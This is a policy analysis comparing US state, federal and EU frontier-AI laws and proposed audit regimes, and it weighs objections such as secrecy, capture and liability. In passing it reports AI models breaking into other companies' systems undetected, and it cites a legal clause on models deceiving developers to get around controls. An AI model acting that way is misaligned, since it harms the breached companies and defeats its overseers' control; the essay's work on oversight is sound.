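A lab that ignored the White House accord would break no law. California, New York and the European Union have passed frontier AI laws that carry penalties, but they mostly require companies to write safety policies, follow them and publish reports.

A law can require a company to follow its own policy, to make no false statements, or to submit to an audit. Suppose a lab promises in its safety framework to test every model for biological-weapons risks before release. The first kind of law makes it illegal to skip the test, and the second makes it illegal to report a test that never took place. But unless an auditor checks the records, prosecutors will probably learn of either offence only from an employee or from the lab itself.

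### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists the subjects a framework has to cover, such as risk thresholds and security, but the company decides what to promise. It can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

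Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a report with each new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require the developer to use any. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly audits. Legislators also put audits into an earlier version of SB 53, but removed them before it passed.

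SB 53 bans AI companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and acted reasonably. A lab that published a false result because an AI model had invented it would therefore have to show that trusting the model was reasonable.

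Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. If skipping a round of tests saved a lab $10 million, a single $1 million fine would not deter the lab even if it were certain to be caught, but the bad publicity might.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so most of the break-ins of 2026 would not have qualified on that ground. Some might have qualified under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

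New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. As amended, it also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and bans false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York does not require an audit.

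### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

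The Act lets a company test its own models. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. But those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed the chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to find another way to show that it complies.

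The companies choose these evaluators, who test models but don't audit the whole business. The full safety report goes to the AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. But the AI Office can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. If European officials have the staff to use these powers, they don't have to rely on an evaluator the company picked.

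| | Must follow its own framework | Ban on false statements | Independent check | Highest ordinary fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if large | Yes | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if large | Yes | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, for companies that sign the code | Covers information given to the Commission | External tests under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
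| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, if large | Covers reports on models | Yearly audit; continuous assessment of the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day |

For a lab with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost the lab $30 million under the FRONTIER Act.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for compulsory audits is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a House bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers.

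The bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety report with each release and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Unlike California's law, it counts a loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. But the 72 hours start only when the company has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so the rule would not by itself have revealed the break-ins that Anthropic failed to notice for months.

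A large developer is one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would have to publish a framework that meets the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, follow it, and hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether it did. The company could choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

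This audit resembles the certification that chemical companies had to obtain under Responsible Care. It would establish whether a lab kept its promises but not whether the promises were good enough. Only very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, or IVO, to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models that only their own staff use. These are developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years.

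The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not withhold a bad one. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. If the IVO thought a catastrophe might be imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

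The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that an earlier draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over a release. The bill allows emergency suspensions but still does not require routine approval before release.

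The developer would choose its IVO from organisations licensed by the Under Secretary. An applicant would have to disclose its funding, show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could lose its licence if those methods became obsolete, or if it had not warned about models it had verified that turned out to lack adequate safeguards. These rules address several faults in company-paid auditing that the Gujarat experiment exposed. But the U.S. House of Representatives text does not assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund or stop a company from replacing a strict auditor. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, somewhat like Gujarat's rechecks, but these assessments would not be random.

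The bill's ban on false statements is weaker than the one in California's SB 53. It mainly covers the reports published with models, and only inaccuracies that the company knows about, while SB 53 also covers misleading blog posts and speeches about catastrophic risk. The difference matters because the bill would largely replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the state laws affected.

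OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the audits at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington in September. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. This support deserves some weight because OpenAI would have to pay for the audits, though it could also gain from having one national rule in place of several state ones.

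The bill has made little visible progress. The House sent it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

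Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But President Trump can veto their bills, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that only a light-touch law would survive.

### Other American proposals

In September, senators were negotiating a different approach, a "duty of care" that would oblige companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the government could also block some models, with federal courts involved. The Commerce Secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants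 to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would override state AI laws. In these accounts, the company supplies the proof and the secretary judges it, so the proof's value would depend on whether anyone independent had checked it first.

Another Senate bill would have required companies to submit models for federal review 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. Government reviewers would not risk losing a fee by reporting bad news, but they would need enough staff to finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require companies to have their models evaluated before release by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testers. CAISI could not block a model,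 and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that CAISI's capacity would limit the strength of the requirement.

Many campaigners want the government to do more than license auditors. In a letter on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The FRONTIER Act would meet the request for audits but only partly meet the request for standards, because the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks while each company identified its own risk thresholds. The Act conflicts with the request on state laws. The letter does not specify who should choose the auditors.

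Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. FINRA is a private organisation that most American brokerage firms must join by law. Its members pay for it, but its own staff examine them, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. The SEC approves its rules and supervises it. An AI body built the same way would stop labs from choosing their own examiners and could pay for specialists more easily than a government agency can. It would also need a law requiring labs to join, because a lab that was free to leave would have little to fear from expulsion.

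| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the checker | Who supervises the checker |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The company; the AI Office can also appoint its own experts | The AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The company | Nobody licenses the auditor; officials receive its report |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The company, from a licensed list | The Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Senate bill on 45-day review | The federal government | Congress and the courts |
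| Coalition letter | Not specified | Not specified, though the government would set the standards |
| Hassabis's body, if it copied FINRA | The body, using its own staff | A federal agency such as the SEC |

### Pressure without a mandate

Insurers, customers and investors could demand audits without waiting for Congress. Insurers have so far tended to avoid covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A business that loses cover this way may have to buy a special policy, and before selling one the insurer can insist on tests, run by itself or by a tester it trusts. But an insurer that has capped its payout at $50 million loses no more from a trillion-dollar catastrophe than from a $50 million accident, so it has little reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risk.

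Underwriters Laboratories gained much of its power from shops that refused to stock uncertified appliances. The nearest equivalent to those shops for AI would be the big cloud platforms, through which many businesses buy their models and which could refuse to offer a model without an audit. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would be requiring audits that could hurt companies they partly own.

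A government can require audits in its contracts and choose the auditor. But it can also use its purchasing power to push labs that need its contracts toward fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company would not lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Contract terms can also change with each administration.

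Investors get more legal protection when a lab sells shares to the public, as Anthropic applied to do in October. American law bans fraud in private share sales, but an investor generally has to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. In a public offering, investors can sue over a material error or omission in the registration statement, the document that describes the company, without proving either. If shares sold at $100 fall to $80 because a false safety claim comes to light, the buyers can seek up to $20 a share. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly, so they have reason to ask for evidence.

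This may already affect what labs disclose. In a November registration statement, Anthropic told investors that its automated-research threshold had been met, which it had not said in the system card published the day before. The two documents covered different questions, but lawyers also read a registration statement with lawsuits in mind. The protection is limited because financial auditors check the accounts and not the virology scores. Shareholders can also recover only their own losses, and a false claim about a danger that never materialises may not move the share price.

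### Whether the tests are good enough to certify anything

Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that the labs' claims about losing control of AI are precise enough to verify. If she is right, a law requiring someone to certify them is premature. The FRONTIER Act is open to this objection because an IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fail if it were 6%, an expected loss of $60 billion. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 6% one, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model.

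But outsiders can learn much of what they need to know without such an estimate. An auditor can already find out whether a lab's filters were on, whether it ran the tests it promised, and whether it left any results out. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act is mostly about facts like these, so requiring it now seems reasonable. It is harder to defend requiring a verdict on whether the risk is acceptable. A law could start by having IVOs publish their evidence and their uncertainty without a pass or fail.

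Audits can also give false comfort. Jim Germer (2026), writing for accountants in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but thinks its oversight would begin too late. Germer argues that it also needs truly independent verification and records made as the work happens. An auditor who arrives months after a test has to rely on whatever the lab kept.

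The bill partly addresses his concern. IVOs would monitor the largest labs continuously, and their reports would have to describe anything they could not examine. Companies and IVOs would also have to keep the material behind each assessment for at least five years. But the bill's record-keeping rules don't require labs to log every test as it runs, so an auditor may never learn about a discarded result. The Under Secretary could fix this by adding logs to the minimum requirements for frameworks. Even then, an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework, so the published summary should state clearly that the audit covered compliance and not safety.

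### Incumbents, secrets and a small circle of evaluators

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would suit it and hurt start-ups. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it does happen. Large toy companies, for example, coped with compulsory testing much more easily than small ones.

Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors, replies in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a handful of companies and not start-ups. The numbers mostly support his claim. A company that has just reached the large tier has spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add about 0.3% to its spending. The release reports and incident rules have no revenue threshold, but few small firms can afford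 the computing for 10²⁶ operations.

A company would need an audit only if it passed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A lab that had spent $5 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would therefore be exempt, even if its staff used the model every day. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although better methods may eventually let companies build dangerous models with less computing power. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid these problems, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the rule applied.

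The labs have good reason to worry about secrets, as the attempt to reach METR's data in May showed. Compulsory audits would put sensitive information in front of more people. The FRONTIER Act would let a company require auditors to work on its premises, restrict their notes and stop them taking material away. It would also exempt IVO reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests. Banks, drug companies and defence contractors already work with inspectors who see their secrets. Some risk always remains, but it is a better argument for controlling how auditors work than for keeping them out.

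Gyges's objection that METR is too close to the labs applies to much of the field. Many evaluators know one another, share ideas about which dangers matter most and depend on a few donors. If all of them overlook the same danger, hiring a second evaluator won't help much. The bill's licensing rules address ties to the AI industry but not a shared outlook or donor. The rules could also worsen the shortage of evaluators, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a lab.

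Compulsory audits might widen the field over time, because steady demand would give accounting firms, universities and security companies a reason to train their own specialists. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are. Evaluators could also publish more of their evidence, as Cotra suggests. A shared outlook is a weakness, but labs that check themselves have it too, and they also have a financial interest in the results.

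### Whether delay would help rivals abroad

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that the greatest risk from AI is that China comes to dominate it, and that the United States should therefore develop it as fast as possible. On this view, any time American labs spend satisfying auditors helps their Chinese competitors. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more mildly that rules should address the main dangers without sacrificing innovation.

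How much a law delays releases depends on its design. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab could keep working and releasing models without waiting for audits or assessments. Only an emergency order would stop a release. The 45-day review would have caused a real delay, since Anthropic released successive versions of its best model only about two months apart. But a company could train its next model while officials reviewed the current one, so each release would come 45 days later without the gap between releases growing.

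Audits also place a less visible burden on staff, because the engineers who answer an auditor's questions are often the ones who build the safeguards. The bill also can do little about a foreign lab that publishes its model for anyone to download. These are good reasons to keep audits focused but weaker reasons to have none, since a lab that can't detect its own models breaking into other companies may also struggle to notice a foreign state stealing those models.

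### Whether liability would work better

Some people would rather make AI companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for victims to sue developers. Liability has an advantage over audits because the company knows its models best and would not have to follow a checklist that may soon be out of date.

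The usual difficulty with liability is that a lab can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the lab is worth. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed charging companies extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger risk. Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of damage, and the evidence shows that the same carelessness had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $1 billion, so a court could add up to $1 billion to the $10 million. The company would then have a strong reason to fix the problem while it could still afford to pay.

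The proposal is ingenious, but it works only if a court can estimate the 1 in 1,000, which is at least as hard as the judgement an IVO would have to make. The victim must also know what happened. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice, so they could not have sued until Anthropic told them.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies understand the risks better than regulators, can pay for the harm they cause, and are likely to be sued for it. AI labs meet the first condition, but for catastrophic harm they fail the second and may fail the third. Shavell concluded that many dangers call for both liability and regulation. Audits would also make lawsuits more effective by leaving records that a victim's lawyers could use.

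The FRONTIER Act would leave developers open to lawsuits, but nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small evaluator might refuse the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But an IVO that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful, and Congress made the auditors of company accounts liable for negligence in 1933. The main penalty left for a negligent IVO would be losing its licence, so much would depend on whether the Under Secretary was willing to revoke it.
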